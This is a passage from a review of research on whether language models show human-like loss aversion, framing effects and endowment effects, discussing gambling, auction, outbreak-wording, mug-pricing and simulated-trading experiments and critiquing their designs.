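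Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (*Mind the (DH) Gap!*, 2026) found a similar divide across 20 models, which they compared with 360 people in the United States who faced the same choices. For each version of each problem, they recorded how often a model picked a given option. They then correlated these rates with those of the people and of an imaginary chooser who always takes the higher expected payoff. The choices of the reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correlated with the imaginary chooser's at 0.86 to 1. For conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the correlations were below 0.5.

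The conversational models did not closely match people either. The highest correlation between any leading model and the human group was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5. Conversational models also changed their choices considerably when the order of the two options was reversed, while reasoning models and people were much more consistent. A departure from expected value does not make a model human-like if it results from the order of the options.

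Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct behaved like a conversational model, while a related model trained for mathematics behaved like a reasoning model. The Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families split in the same way. Ge and colleagues conclude that training for mathematical reasoning is a key factor in this divide. That would also explain Tak and colleagues' result, since a model that calculates expected value gives losses no extra weight.

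In another version, Ge and colleagues replaced the stated probabilities with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs, which made the arithmetic harder. Every leading model then moved away from choosing the highest expected payoff. The shift was moderate for the leading reasoning models but large for the conversational ones and for most of the smaller open reasoning models. A negotiator rarely knows the exact chance that an offer will fail, so a model's accuracy with stated odds may overstate how closely it follows expected value in a negotiation.

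Ge and colleagues' experiment gives no usable value of λ, the weight of a loss relative to a gain, because it framed each problem as either gains or losses. Fitting the standard curve gave several reasoning models a λ of 1,000, the highest value allowed. The researchers therefore measured how predictably each model chose among gains and among losses, and used the ratio as a rough stand-in for loss aversion, although it measures consistency rather than the relative weight of losses. By that measure, people and GPT-4.1 had almost no loss aversion, because their choices between losses with stated odds were close to random.

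### Models that prospect theory does not fit

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, obtained the most erratic estimates. They gave seven models 35 pairs of lotteries that economists had designed for households in Vietnam, whose λ was 2.63, and showed each model every pair 256 times. Before interpreting λ, they checked whether the fitted curve predicted the choices to within 20 percentage points on average and did clearly better than guessing.

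| Model | λ | Passed both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.01 | no |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.01 | yes |
| Mistral 7B | 0.57 | yes |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.21 | yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.50 | yes |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1.91 | no |
| GPT-5 mini | 4.00 | yes |

Qwen2.5 14B's λ of 1.91 is the most human-like in the table, but the model failed both checks. 0.01 and 4.00 appear to be the lower and upper limits of the search. When an estimate is at a limit, the best-fitting value may lie beyond it, or the choices may not determine λ at all. GPT-5 mini's 4.00 is therefore not good evidence that the model weighs losses four times as much as gains.

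The lotteries make moderate values of λ hard to distinguish. Only seven of the 35 pairs involve losses. One offers a choice between an even chance of winning 4 or losing 4 and an even chance of winning 30 or losing 21. If every unit of money counts the same, a chooser prefers the first lottery only when λ is above about 1.5. The next lower switching point among the seven pairs is about 0.3. Any λ between 0.3 and 1.5 therefore leads to the same preferences in all seven pairs, and the estimate within that range depends on how often the model chooses the option it doesn't prefer. The difference between Mistral's 0.57 and Qwen2.5 32B's 1.21 may be weak evidence that they treat losses differently.

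Wang and colleagues also limited how the models could reason. The open models had to reply with a single label, and GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash could reason but not calculate expected values. The aim was to get quick, intuitive answers like those economists ask people for. But calculating expected values seems to bring reasoning models to a λ of 1, so the results describe how these models choose when they are told not to reason freely. An agent negotiating for a firm would normally be allowed to calculate them.

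In a second stage, Wang and colleagues replaced the numerical probabilities in the prompts to the five open models with words. They first found which percentage each model treated as equivalent to a phrase such as "highly likely", then chose phrases that roughly preserved the original odds. λ still changed, with Mistral's going from 0.57 to as low as 0.01 and as high as 2.26, depending on which options contained words. Qwen2.5 32B's varied less, ranging from 0.95 to 2.01.

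In the mildest version, words appeared only in lotteries without losses, yet Mistral's λ still fell to 0.01, even though the wording of the gambles that identify λ had not changed. The model's earlier answers stayed in the prompt and may have influenced later ones, or the fit may have adjusted λ to make up for changes elsewhere in the curve. Either way, this λ is not stable enough to carry over from a gambling test to a negotiation.

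### From a fitted curve to a human-like preference

Prospect theory can closely fit a model's choices even when they aren't human-like, because a good fit shows only that the choices are regular. Always taking the option with the higher expected value, for example, is a special case of the theory, with λ = 1, straight value curves and undistorted probabilities. In Ge and colleagues' experiment, a prospect-theory curve reproduced GPT-5.1's choices almost perfectly, with a correlation of 1.00, compared with 0.79 for people. The fit was closer for GPT-5.1 because its choices were more predictable.

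A preference for certainty can also produce a λ slightly above 1. A model might weigh gains and losses equally but give up a sure outcome only for an extra $2 of possible gain. With $10 at risk, it would accept the gamble only if the possible gain were at least $12, which looks like a λ of 1.2. With $100 at risk, the minimum would be $102, for a λ of 1.02. The constant in Tak and colleagues' curve can account for this fixed premium, but Marks and Vollberg's curves have no such constant. When the expected values were equal, eight of their nine models took the gamble less than 40% of the time, including in choices with no possible loss. Some of the small excess over 1 in their estimates may therefore reflect a preference for the sure option.

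Tak and colleagues observed a similar caution in a task without losses. For the same prize, most of their models strongly preferred to draw from an urn in which half the balls won than from one with an unknown mix. In a negotiation, such a model might take a sure offer over a better but uncertain one and look loss-averse when it is only avoiding unknown odds.

Memorisation is harder to rule out. Prospect theory's standard problems appear in textbooks, articles and lecture notes, so they are probably in the models' training text. A model might repeat the answer most people gave, which would make it look loss-averse. It might also repeat the textbook advice to compare expected values, which would push λ towards 1, so memorisation could explain either a human-like or a neutral result. Ross and colleagues changed the original prompts but say they cannot exclude memorisation. Ge and colleagues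 wrote new problems that resemble the classic ones, while Wang and colleagues kept the published amounts.

None of these studies tests for memorisation directly. Researchers could do so by giving the same model a published problem and several disguised versions, with new amounts and a new story but the same structure. If λ was close to 2 in the published problem and close to 1 in the others, recall would be the likely cause. Similar values of λ across all versions would count against recall of particular answers, although the model might still have learned the general lesson.

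The stakes are imaginary too. Tversky and Kahneman's students also chose between hypothetical sums, but they knew what losing money was like. A model can treat the question very differently. When Qwen3 8B was asked whether it preferred to receive $20 or $30, its written reasoning included the point that an AI cannot receive money and the conclusion that it should answer "Indifferent", but it then answered $30. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a model's stated choices match what it would actually do.

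The imaginary sums were also small, at most £12 in Marks and Vollberg's test and $14 in Tak and colleagues'. People are not always loss-averse at such stakes either. A λ near 1 in these tests does not show how a model would treat a $50,000 loss on a contract, where the money belongs to a principal and the prompt may describe the loss as a failure.

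## Describing the same payoffs as gains or as losses

A framing test changes only how the options are described and keeps every payoff and probability the same, so any change in choices is a framing effect. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) used a matched pair of descriptions in which an outbreak threatens 600 people and the model must choose a response programme.

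| | Gain wording | Loss wording |
|---|---|---|
| **Sure option** | 200 people are saved for certain | 400 people will die for certain |
| **Risky option** | 1-in-3 chance that all 600 are saved, otherwise no one | 1-in-3 chance that nobody dies, otherwise all 600 |

In both versions, the sure programme leaves 200 people alive and the risky one leaves 200 alive on average. Prospect theory still predicts that people will switch from the sure programme under the gain wording to the risky one under the loss wording. Under the gain wording, the reference point is that everyone dies, and each survivor is a gain. The value curve flattens as gains grow, so saving 600 people is worth less than three times as much as saving 200. On Tversky and Kahneman's median curve, using the stated probabilities without weighting them, the risky programme is worth about 88% as much as the sure one. Under the loss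 wording, the reference point is that everyone lives, and each death is a loss. The curve also flattens as losses grow, so the risky programme is about 95% as bad as the sure one.

λ plays no part in this, because neither version mixes gains with losses. A test of this kind can therefore give evidence of a reference point, but it does not measure loss aversion.

### Six models that answered directly

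Chandramouli and Gernand gave six models four such scenarios, each in both wordings. The scenarios involved the outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. The models had to answer with a single letter. In a second condition, they could first open up to four of seven information cards on topics such as cost, timing and the worst case.

| Model | Chose sure option, gain wording | Chose sure option, loss wording | Gap in points | Gap with up to four cards |
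|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 7 |

Every model gambled more under the loss wording, as people usually do. The cards reduced the gap between the wordings for all but GPT-4o mini, but this does not show that information removes the framing effect. Most of the cards gave reasons to avoid the gamble, which would push a model towards the sure option under either wording. They also described outcomes both as things kept and as things lost.

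Paraphrasing the scenarios without changing the numbers or the frame also changed the gap without cards, by 7 to 50 points depending on the model. Once GPT-4.1 could read cards, almost all of its remaining gap came from the outbreak scenario. It chose the sure programme in all 90 runs where 200 people "are saved" but in only 66 of 90 where 400 "will die". It may have recognised a famous textbook problem or reacted to the mention of death. The two versions are also not exactly equivalent, because the first omits what happens to the other 400 people.

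A comparison with 198 students is less informative because the students always saw the gain-worded scenarios first, and those scenarios covered different topics from the loss-worded ones. Among decisions made after opening at most one card, the students chose the sure option 69% of the time under gain wording and 49% under loss wording.

### Whether reasoning removes the effect

Chandramouli and Gernand tested no reasoning models, citing the finding by Ge and colleagues that such models are largely insensitive to framing. That finding comes from a different kind of test, in which the payoffs change sign. For example, a choice between an 80% chance of winning 5,000 and a sure 3,500 becomes a choice between an 80% chance of losing 5,000 and a sure loss of 3,500. Ge and colleagues count a chooser as consistent if its preference reverses when the sign changes. Someone who maximises expected payoff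 meets this standard by taking the gamble for gains and the sure option for losses. Someone with the typical human pattern also meets it, by taking the sure gain and then gambling to avoid the sure loss. A high consistency score therefore does not rule out a framing effect.

In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios about decisions in health, finance, careers and law, and stated the same odds as either the chance of success or the chance of not succeeding. Seven models had to answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain" to the proposed action. The answer changed with the wording in 32.4% of cases. The rate was 33.4% for GPT-5 and 32.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Ge and colleagues had classed among the insensitive reasoning models. It was lower for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (22.8%) and highest for GPT-4o mini (63.3%).

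Only 0.63% of cases flipped between "yes" and "no". The most common change was from "uncertain" under the gain wording to "no" under the loss wording. To check for random variation, the researchers repeated a sample of conversational versions three times each with three of the models. Answers differed substantially more between wordings than between repeats of the same wording.

In the advice task, the loss wording made models more cautious about an uncertain action, whereas in the outbreak problem it made them gamble. So loss wording does not always make a model take more risk. A simpler explanation for the advice result is that mentioning failure draws attention to it.

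### Stories, and the same choice in symbols

*An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) tested GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended reasoning. Each scenario offered three options worth half a point on average: a sure half point, an even chance of one point, or a one-in-four chance of two points. The gain version described the points as something to win, and the loss version described them mostly as a way to prevent or reverse a loss. The table shows how often the five models together took the sure option, counting Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended reasoning as two models.

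| Scenario | Gain version | Loss version |
|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 89% | 8% |
| Border dispute | 68% | 25% |
| Border dispute, in French | 40% | 25% |
| Maritime crisis | 55% | 24% |
| Business merger | 62% | 66% |
| Trade route | 82% | 88% |
| Career change | 42% | 87% |

In the championship game and the territorial disputes, the models took more risk in the loss version, as prospect theory predicts. They took less risk in the loss version of the career scenario, and the wording made little difference in the merger and trade scenarios. Models that reasoned at length were not consistently less affected by the wording. o3 calculated the expected values in about 85% of its answers to the military scenarios, but still took significantly more risk in the loss version of two of the three scenarios written in English.

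But the two versions of a story often describe different situations. In the championship game, the team is tied in one version and trails by 15 points with two minutes left in the other. A coach who is 15 points behind has good reason to take a big risk, whether or not he is loss-averse. GPT-4o likewise explained that only the riskiest tactic offered a realistic chance. A guaranteed job is also more attractive when the worker's industry is collapsing, which could explain the reversed result in the career scenario.

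Payne then removed the stories and gave GPT-4o and o3 the same choice in mathematical notation. The starting state was either at a reference point of zero or below it, and the three actions had the same odds and payoffs as before. The framing effect disappeared. o3 rated the actions equally good in all 200 runs, and GPT-4o did so in 196. When Payne required a choice, both models picked the sure option every time under either frame.

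Payne concludes that the bias comes with the language of the scenarios. But the mathematical prompt also told the model to value each change from the starting point as V(Δ) = Δ. This rule is linear and gives equal weight to gains and losses of the same size. Any model that follows it must find the three actions equal, so the test rules out a framing effect as well as removing the story. A better control would keep the sure and risky options, drop the story, and leave the model to decide how much each outcome is worth.

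When required to choose, the models preferred the sure option even when the prompt had told them to be neutral about risk and they had calculated that the options were tied. As in the gambles with λ slightly above 1, models can prefer the sure option without giving losses extra weight.

### Bidding in an auction

A negotiator's payoff depends on what others do. The closest framing test in such a setting is in *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026), where GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B bid in second-price auctions. Three bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The best strategy is to bid exactly what the prize is worth to you. Suppose it is worth $30 and you bid $27. If the best rival bid is $25, you win and pay $25, as you would have after bidding $30. If the best rival bid is $28, you lose the auction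 and miss a profit of $2. Bidding low can therefore reduce your profit but never increase it, so even a cautious bidder has no reason to do it.

On average, the models bid $2.67 too low. The researchers then described the payoffs in different ways without changing the rules. A gain frame emphasised that bidders could only gain. A loss frame gave each bidder a starting sum equal to the prize's maximum possible value, described outcomes as losses from that sum, and told bidders to "Think carefully about what you might lose". An endowment frame also gave a starting sum and described the payment as a deduction from it. The average shortfall was $2.51 with the gain frame, $3.44 with the loss frame and $3.40 with the endowment frame. A fourth frame, which contrasted selling and buying prices, reduced the shortfall to $2.17.

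Zhu and colleagues say the lower bids under the loss and endowment frames are the opposite of what "a naive application of loss aversion" would predict. They do not explain the prediction, but presumably bidders who feel they have something to lose would treat missing the prize as a loss and bid more to avoid it.

Loss aversion could just as simply predict the opposite shift if a bidder counts the prize as a gain and the payment as a loss. A price p is then acceptable only while λp is less than the prize's value v, so the highest worthwhile bid is v/λ, or $25 when v = $30 and λ = 1.2. The endowment frame encourages this view by describing the payment as money taken from the bidder. The direction of the shift alone therefore cannot show whether the models are loss-averse.

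Another experiment in the paper makes it unlikely that loss aversion explains most of the underbidding seen without a gain or loss frame. It used an ascending auction, in which the price rises step by step and each bidder decides whether to stay in. The payoffs follow the same rule as in the sealed-bid auction, so a bidder who gave payments extra weight should drop out early. But the average shortfall was only $0.10 to $1.20, depending on the model, compared with $0.50 to $5.30 for sealed bids.

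The models' written plans suggest a different mistake. In many plans, the model said it would bid just under its value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense only if winners pay their own bid. GPT-4o stated this intention in 60% to 68% of its plans, whether the winner paid the first-, second- or third-highest bid.

Neither frame significantly increased the average bidding error after correction for the 20 prompt changes that the researchers compared. Ignoring whether a bid was too high or too low, the average error was $3.13 in the comparison group, $3.73 with the loss frame and $4.00 with the endowment frame. These bids therefore give no firm evidence of an endowment effect.

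### Ranking schools, and more capable models

Zhu and colleagues used the same frames in a matching market, where four models played students and ranked four schools. Under the deferred acceptance procedure, a rejected student moves to the next school on their list without penalty, so an honest ranking is always best. Without a frame, the models put 4.2% of pairs of schools in the wrong order. Most frames raised this error rate. The endowment frame was among the most harmful, and the frame about selling and buying prices raised the rate to about 12.6% in the models with data.

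Students in this market pay nothing, so the frames describe payments that never happen. Loss aversion gives no obvious reason to rank schools dishonestly under these frames. The extra errors suggest that an irrelevant description can confuse a model, and the same confusion may explain some of the lower bids in the auctions.

All four models were old by late 2026, and the researchers chose them partly because they still made mistakes. The researchers also tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose ordinary bids were off by only $0.03 on average. But they report these models' results only for the standard auctions and various explanations of the rules, not for the gain, loss or endowment frames, so the near-perfect bidding is not evidence that these models would be unaffected by a loss frame.

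Wording can still mislead a capable model about the rules, even when it mentions no loss. When the rules described the payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids, Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to $8.70. In many of its plans, it correctly derived the best strategy for a different auction, in which winners pay their own bid. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini were unaffected.

### A vote with two descriptions

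In the test with the most models, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, asked 82 models from 11 families to vote for A or B. People who choose A always survive, but people who choose B survive only if enough others choose it too. The first prompt emphasised that choosing A guarantees your own survival, and the second emphasised that everyone survives if most people choose B, so the test did not contrast gains with losses.

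The models chose B in 4.3% of runs with the first prompt and 68.8% with the second. All three Mistral models went from never choosing B to always choosing it. In the DeepSeek family, the share rose from 25% to 35%, which was not statistically significant. The share rose less among answers with visible reasoning (from 0.3% to 25.4%) than among the rest (from 5.4% to 81.1%). This comparison was exploratory, and the two groups may contain different mixes of models.

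Both prompts mention death, so the shift cannot come from introducing a loss in only one of them. The safety of A is explicit in the first prompt but has to be inferred in the second. The wording may also change how a model expects others to vote. If it expects most people to choose B, then B seems safe, and choosing it helps protect the others. A model could therefore switch for strategic reasons, with no change in how it weighs its own survival.

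### A reference point or a reaction to words

If these shifts come from a reference point, moving that point should change a model's choices even when the prompt contains no emotional or cautionary language. If they come from words such as "lose" and "careful", adding those words should change the model's choices even when what counts as a loss stays the same.

None of these experiments separates the effect of loss wording from the effect of the reference point. Chandramouli and Gernand found gaps of at least 23 points in both halves of their design, so the effect does not depend on one topic. But their loss version always used the words "lost" or "die", so the wording changed together with any reference point it suggested. In the auctions, the loss frame gave the bidder a starting sum, described outcomes as losses, and included an instruction to think carefully. The gain frame had no matching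 instruction to think carefully about possible gains.

Instructions about caution can change bids without changing any payoff. When Zhu and colleagues told their bidders to be risk-averse, with the example of paying at most $4 for an even chance of $10, the average shortfall grew to $4.71, even though the best bid was still the prize's full value. A negotiating prompt that says "be careful not to lose money on this sale" could have a similar effect, which a researcher might mistake for loss aversion.

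Even in people, a change in choice does not always mean that the reference point has changed. Payne cites work by the psychologist David Mandel, who found that the effect in the disease problem largely disappears after accounting for how people interpret the numbers. For example, someone who takes "200 people are saved" to mean at least 200 has good reason to prefer the sure programme.

Researchers could test whether a reference point or cautious wording explains a model's offers by varying the earlier price and the wording independently. The model could play a carpenter who can make a table for $60. In half the prompts, her last table would have sold for $90, and in the other half for $70, with no mention of losses. Within each half, some prompts would add a warning to be careful. If her offers depended on the earlier price even without the warning, that would be evidence of a reference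 point, once a test with an irrelevant number had ruled out anchoring. If they changed only with the warning, the wording would be the better explanation.

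## How models price what they own

An endowment test varies who owns an object rather than how a prompt describes the payoffs. A language model that behaved like Kahneman and colleagues' students would ask more to sell a mug than it would pay to buy one. When Tak and colleagues asked several models for both prices in January 2026, the selling prices were lower than the buying prices. Yet in simulated stock markets, model traders have been slightly more likely to sell shares worth more than they paid for them, as if the purchase price were a reference point.

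### Two tests of ownership

Researchers test people for the endowment effect in two main ways. One compares owners' selling prices (WTA) with non-owners' buying prices (WTP). The other offers a swap. In 1989 the economist Jack Knetsch gave some people a mug and others a chocolate bar, then let them exchange one for the other. Most people kept whatever they had received. If ownership made no difference, about the same share of both groups would have ended up with a mug.

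A swap involves no prices, so a habit of haggling can't explain the result, though inertia can. A swap also shows only which object someone prefers. Comparing buying and selling prices measures how much ownership changes an object's value.

A model owns nothing and has no use for a mug, so the experimenter has to assign ownership in the prompt. In a pricing test, the experimenter tells the model in one session that it has the mug and in another that it doesn't. In a swap test, the experimenter would give the model a mug and offer it a pen in half the sessions, and do the reverse in the other half. In both tests, the model writes what an owner might answer and gives up nothing when it trades.

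### A rare coin and a thousand management decisions

In an early test that resembled a swap, Suri, Slater and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?*, asked GPT-3.5 to take the perspective of a coin collector who had found an extremely rare coin two years earlier and had just found the only other one. The two coins were indistinguishable, and the collector had agreed to give one to a museum. GPT-3.5 kept the coin found first in 37 of 40 sessions, and 34 of 40 people made the same choice. The researchers reversed the order of the options in some sessions, so a preference for whichever option was listed first does not explain the result.

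The experiment used no prices because GPT-3.5 tended to avoid questions about money. But the collector already owns both coins by the time of the choice, so the experiment tests the effect of how long someone has owned a thing rather than whether they own it. The coins are also identical, so even a slight preference would decide the choice.

When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 for its reasons, it most often mentioned the older coin's sentimental value. That is a plausible thing to write about a collector, but it is weak evidence that the model would price its own side's goods higher in a negotiation. GPT-3.5 also cited the older coin's historical importance, sometimes as a reason to keep it and sometimes as a reason to give it to the museum.

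In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases, using 1,000 pairs of prompts for each bias. The prompts cast the model as a manager in one of 200 business scenarios. To test for the endowment effect, one prompt in each pair asked for the lowest price the manager would accept to give up an asset, and the other asked for the highest price the manager would pay for it. The model answered by choosing one of 11 percentages from 0% to 100%.

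The score was the difference between the two answers divided by the larger one. For example, answers of 60% for selling and 50% for buying give about 0.17, and equal answers give zero. GPT-4o averaged 0.06, which it would reach if about a third of its pairs of answers had that 10-point gap and the rest had none. The endowment effect ranked 27th of the 30 biases by average score across all the models.

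GPT-4o scored much higher on the loss-aversion test, at 0.62. This is puzzling if loss aversion causes the endowment effect, but the score may not reflect loss aversion. The test offered a choice between a sure gain and a gamble with equal chances of winning more than twice that amount or losing that amount. If the possible win is 2.5 times the sure gain, the gamble is worth only three quarters of the sure gain on average, so even a model with a λ of 1 would refuse it.

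Malberg and colleagues also found that the models, unlike most people, tended to prefer change to the status quo. Inertia is therefore unlikely to make these models keep what they have in a swap test. The test might even understate an endowment effect, because a general preference for change would make the models more likely to swap.

### Selling prices below buying prices

Tak and colleagues used everyday objects, including a ceramic mug, a spiral notebook, a ballpoint pen, a USB drive, a travel umbrella, an insulated lunch bag and a raffle ticket. Each had a short neutral description, such as "11 oz plain white ceramic coffee mug, new, no logo." In the selling prompt, they told the model "You have just been given this brand new item" and asked for the minimum price it would accept. In the buying prompt, they told the model that it did not own the item and asked for the maximum it would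 pay. Both answers had to be a single dollar price.

The researchers averaged the prices over all the items and subtracted the buying price (WTP) from the selling price (WTA). An endowment effect would make the result positive. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, with reasoning switched on, the average selling price was $5.17 and the average buying price was $7.89, a gap of −$2.72. The gap was also negative for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3-7B.

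Qwen3's selling price was about two thirds of its buying price, whereas in Kahneman and colleagues' experiment with randomly drawn prices, the median owner's price was more than two and a half times the median buyer's. The two differences are clearly in opposite directions, but the ratios are not strictly comparable, because the students in that experiment valued only a mug, while Qwen3's averages mix cheap and more expensive items.

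Tak and colleagues then tried to change the gap by inducing emotions, because sadness is known to lower people's selling prices and raise their buying prices, while disgust lowers both. They induced each emotion either by describing it in the prompt or by adding an associated pattern to the model's internal activity. The table shows the average prices in dollars, including prices from two further selling prompts.

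| Condition (Qwen3 4B) | Selling | Buying | Gap | Selling to "get rid of it" | Selling a gift to an interested buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No emotion | 5.17 | 7.89 | −2.72 | 3.84 | 4.13 |
| Sadness in the prompt | 4.45 | 7.44 | −2.99 | 3.75 | 4.59 |
| Disgust in the prompt | 3.18 | 4.82 | −1.64 | 2.53 | 3.97 |
| Sadness added internally | 5.21 | 9.95 | −4.74 | 5.23 | 3.97 |
| Disgust added internally | 4.12 | 10.14 | −6.02 | 3.28 | 3.48 |

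The gap stayed negative in every condition. Disgust in the prompt lowered both the selling and buying prices, as it does in people, but disgust added internally raised the buying price.

### Why a model might sell low and buy high

One explanation is that the model assumes an owner who is selling an object no longer wants it. Tak and colleagues tested this with two further selling prompts. In one, the model had bought the item but wanted to get rid of it. In the other, the item was an unexpected gift and someone else wanted to buy it.

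Without any induced emotion, the model's average selling price was $3.84 when the prompt described it as wanting to get rid of the item and $4.13 under the gift wording, which gave it an interested buyer. Tak and colleagues report that the gift wording raised the price across conditions, but their figures show an exception. When sadness was added internally, the average price was $3.97 under the gift wording and $5.23 under the other. The selling price was below the buying price in every condition under both wordings, so the researchers conclude that wanting to get rid of the item does not fully explain the gap.

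The test leaves more room than the paper's conclusion suggests for the possibility that the owner wants to be rid of the item, because neither new prompt describes an owner who would be happy to keep it. The original prompt already presented the item as something the model had just been given, so the gift version mainly added a willing buyer. A prompt saying that the owner liked the mug and used it every day would be a better way to rule out this explanation.

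Tak and colleagues also suggest that training models to be helpful makes them default to fair prices instead of looking after their own interests. But a model that defaulted to a fair price of $6.50 would name that price as both buyer and seller, leaving no gap. The reversal requires the model to favour the other side in both roles. If it asked about 20% less than the fair price when selling and offered about 20% more when buying, it would ask for $5.20 and offer $7.80, close to Qwen3's averages.

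The words "minimum" and "maximum" could produce the same pattern without any generosity. If a model has learned that such items usually cost between $5 and $8, it might answer $5 when asked for a minimum and $8 when asked for a maximum. Those answers would reflect market prices rather than what the item is worth to an owner.

Yes-or-no choices could help separate these explanations. At each price, the model would choose whether to keep the mug or sell it and, in other sessions, whether to buy the mug or keep the money. If the reversed gap disappeared, the words "minimum" and "maximum" would be the likely cause. If it remained, the researcher could draw the price at random, as Kahneman and colleagues did, so that a model could no longer give the buyer a bargain by stating a low minimum.

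### What a stated price measures

The human version of the pricing test has long been controversial. In 2005 Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler gave participants detailed training in the pricing procedure, paid practice rounds and anonymity, and found no significant gap between willingness to accept (WTA) and willingness to pay (WTP) for mugs. They argued that earlier gaps might have arisen because participants misunderstood the procedure, rather than because they preferred what they owned.

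If a prompt asks for a price without saying how the sale will work, a model may treat its answer as an opening offer. This would weaken any finding that a model asks more as an owner than it would pay as a buyer, including GPT-4o's small positive score. But haggling raises selling prices and lowers buying prices, so it can't explain Qwen3's reversed gap of −$2.72. If Qwen3 was haggling at all, its true gap was even more negative.

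Experience affects the endowment effect in people too. In 2003 John List reported experiments at a sports memorabilia market in which ordinary visitors were reluctant to swap an item they had just received, but experienced dealers showed little reluctance. A model playing a manager who trades for a firm is more like a dealer than an ordinary visitor, so the lack of a large endowment effect in Malberg and colleagues' scenarios may be quite human-like.

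In an auction, a low reserve price (the minimum at which the item will sell) can also be a good tactic, so it does not show that the seller values the item less. In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025), models and people played sellers in second-price auctions. People set an average reserve of 27.3, and the models tended to set lower ones. The models still earned at least as much, because their items sold more often and competition between bidders raised the final price.

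Models differ widely in the compensation they accept, even when ownership is not involved. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) offered six models between €0.10 and €1,000 to put up with inconveniences such as waiting or a painful stimulus. For pain at half the tolerance threshold, Llama, Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude began to accept at €1 to €5, GPT-4o began at almost €150, and Mixtral refused every amount. Yet Mixtral tended to accept any payment for waiting another hour for a food delivery. None of the models would feel the pain or the hunger, so each had to choose a suitable answer, as a model must when it prices a mug.

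Researchers can estimate a model's willingness to pay (WTP) without asking it for a price by having it choose between complete offers. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had models act as assistants and choose between two hotel rooms for a user, in 240 pairs that varied the price, floor, view and other features. They fitted a curve to the choices and derived WTP by comparing each feature's effect with that of price. For example, if a harbour view increased a room's chance of being chosen as much as a HK$300 price cut did, the model's implied WTP for the view would be HK$300.

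In Reusens and colleagues' test, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave usable results, generally with a higher willingness to pay than a human study had found. Smaller models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, did not give usable results, with problems that included always choosing the first room and apparently preferring higher prices. These failures are a reason for caution about the small models in Tak and colleagues' test, although Qwen3 could reason before answering there, while Reusens and colleagues required models to answer with only A or B.

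The hotel method measures only willingness to pay (WTP), but a researcher could extend it to ownership. The assistant would decide whether users who already have a room with a harbour view should give it up for a refund, and whether users with a city view should pay for an upgrade. The refund and upgrade price at which its decisions change would give willingness to accept (WTA) and WTP without using the words "minimum" and "maximum". As in a real negotiation on a principal's behalf, the owner would be a person who could enjoy the view.

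Using the word "endowment" in a prompt is a poor substitute for such a design. In Zhu and colleagues' auction, bidders received a starting sum but never owned the prize, so their bids don't show how owners price things.

### Traders that sell their winners

An owner may also care about what an object cost. Investors often sell shares that have risen above the purchase price and keep those that have fallen below it, which economists call the disposition effect. One explanation, from prospect theory, is that investors use the purchase price as their reference point, and selling below it turns a paper loss into a real one.

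Ouyang and Sui (2026) looked for the endowment effect in *Dissecting AI Trading*, using simulated markets with 14 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3. Each market had either 20 copies of one model or 12 copies of each of two models. Every trader started with 100 units of cash and four shares of the only stock, and traded for 20 rounds. Each round, cash earned 5% interest and each share paid an average dividend of 0.7. At the end, the experimenters bought back every share for 14, so a share was worth 14 throughout.

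The researchers compared the latest market price with the average price each trader had paid. When the market price was higher, traders were 3.9 percentage points more likely to offer more shares for sale than they tried to buy, after controlling for differences between traders, rounds and simulations. The traders also forecast future prices. Controlling for these forecasts reduced the effect only slightly, to 3.3 points, so traders were not selling shares that had gained value merely because they expected the price to fall.

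This supports the idea that the purchase price acts as a reference point, but the design allows another explanation. The models never bought their first four shares, and Ouyang and Sui set the purchase price of those shares at 14, which was also their true worth. For a trader who bought no more, the shares therefore showed a gain exactly when they were overpriced, which is when a profit-maximising trader should sell. Taking price forecasts into account does not fully rule this out, because a trader can expect the price to keep rising and still know that the share is overpriced.

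Comparing traders who buy more shares with those who don't could help separate the explanations. Suppose one trader buys four more shares at 18, raising its average purchase price to 16, while another keeps only its original four. If the market price is 15, the stock is overpriced for both, but only the second trader has a gain. If the second trader were more willing to sell, that would be much better evidence of a reference point. Ouyang and Sui's estimate adjusts for the round and for the simulation separately, so it does not isolate comparisons between traders facing the same price at the same moment.

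The traders' regular updates listed their cash, shares, recent trades and the last three market prices, but not their average purchase price. A model could use that average only if it calculated it from past trades or tracked it in its notes. It may instead have reacted to the price of its latest purchase or to a recent high. *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a share bought for $300 that rises to $400 and then drops to $350, which is a $50 gain compared with the purchase price but a $50 loss compared with the peak.

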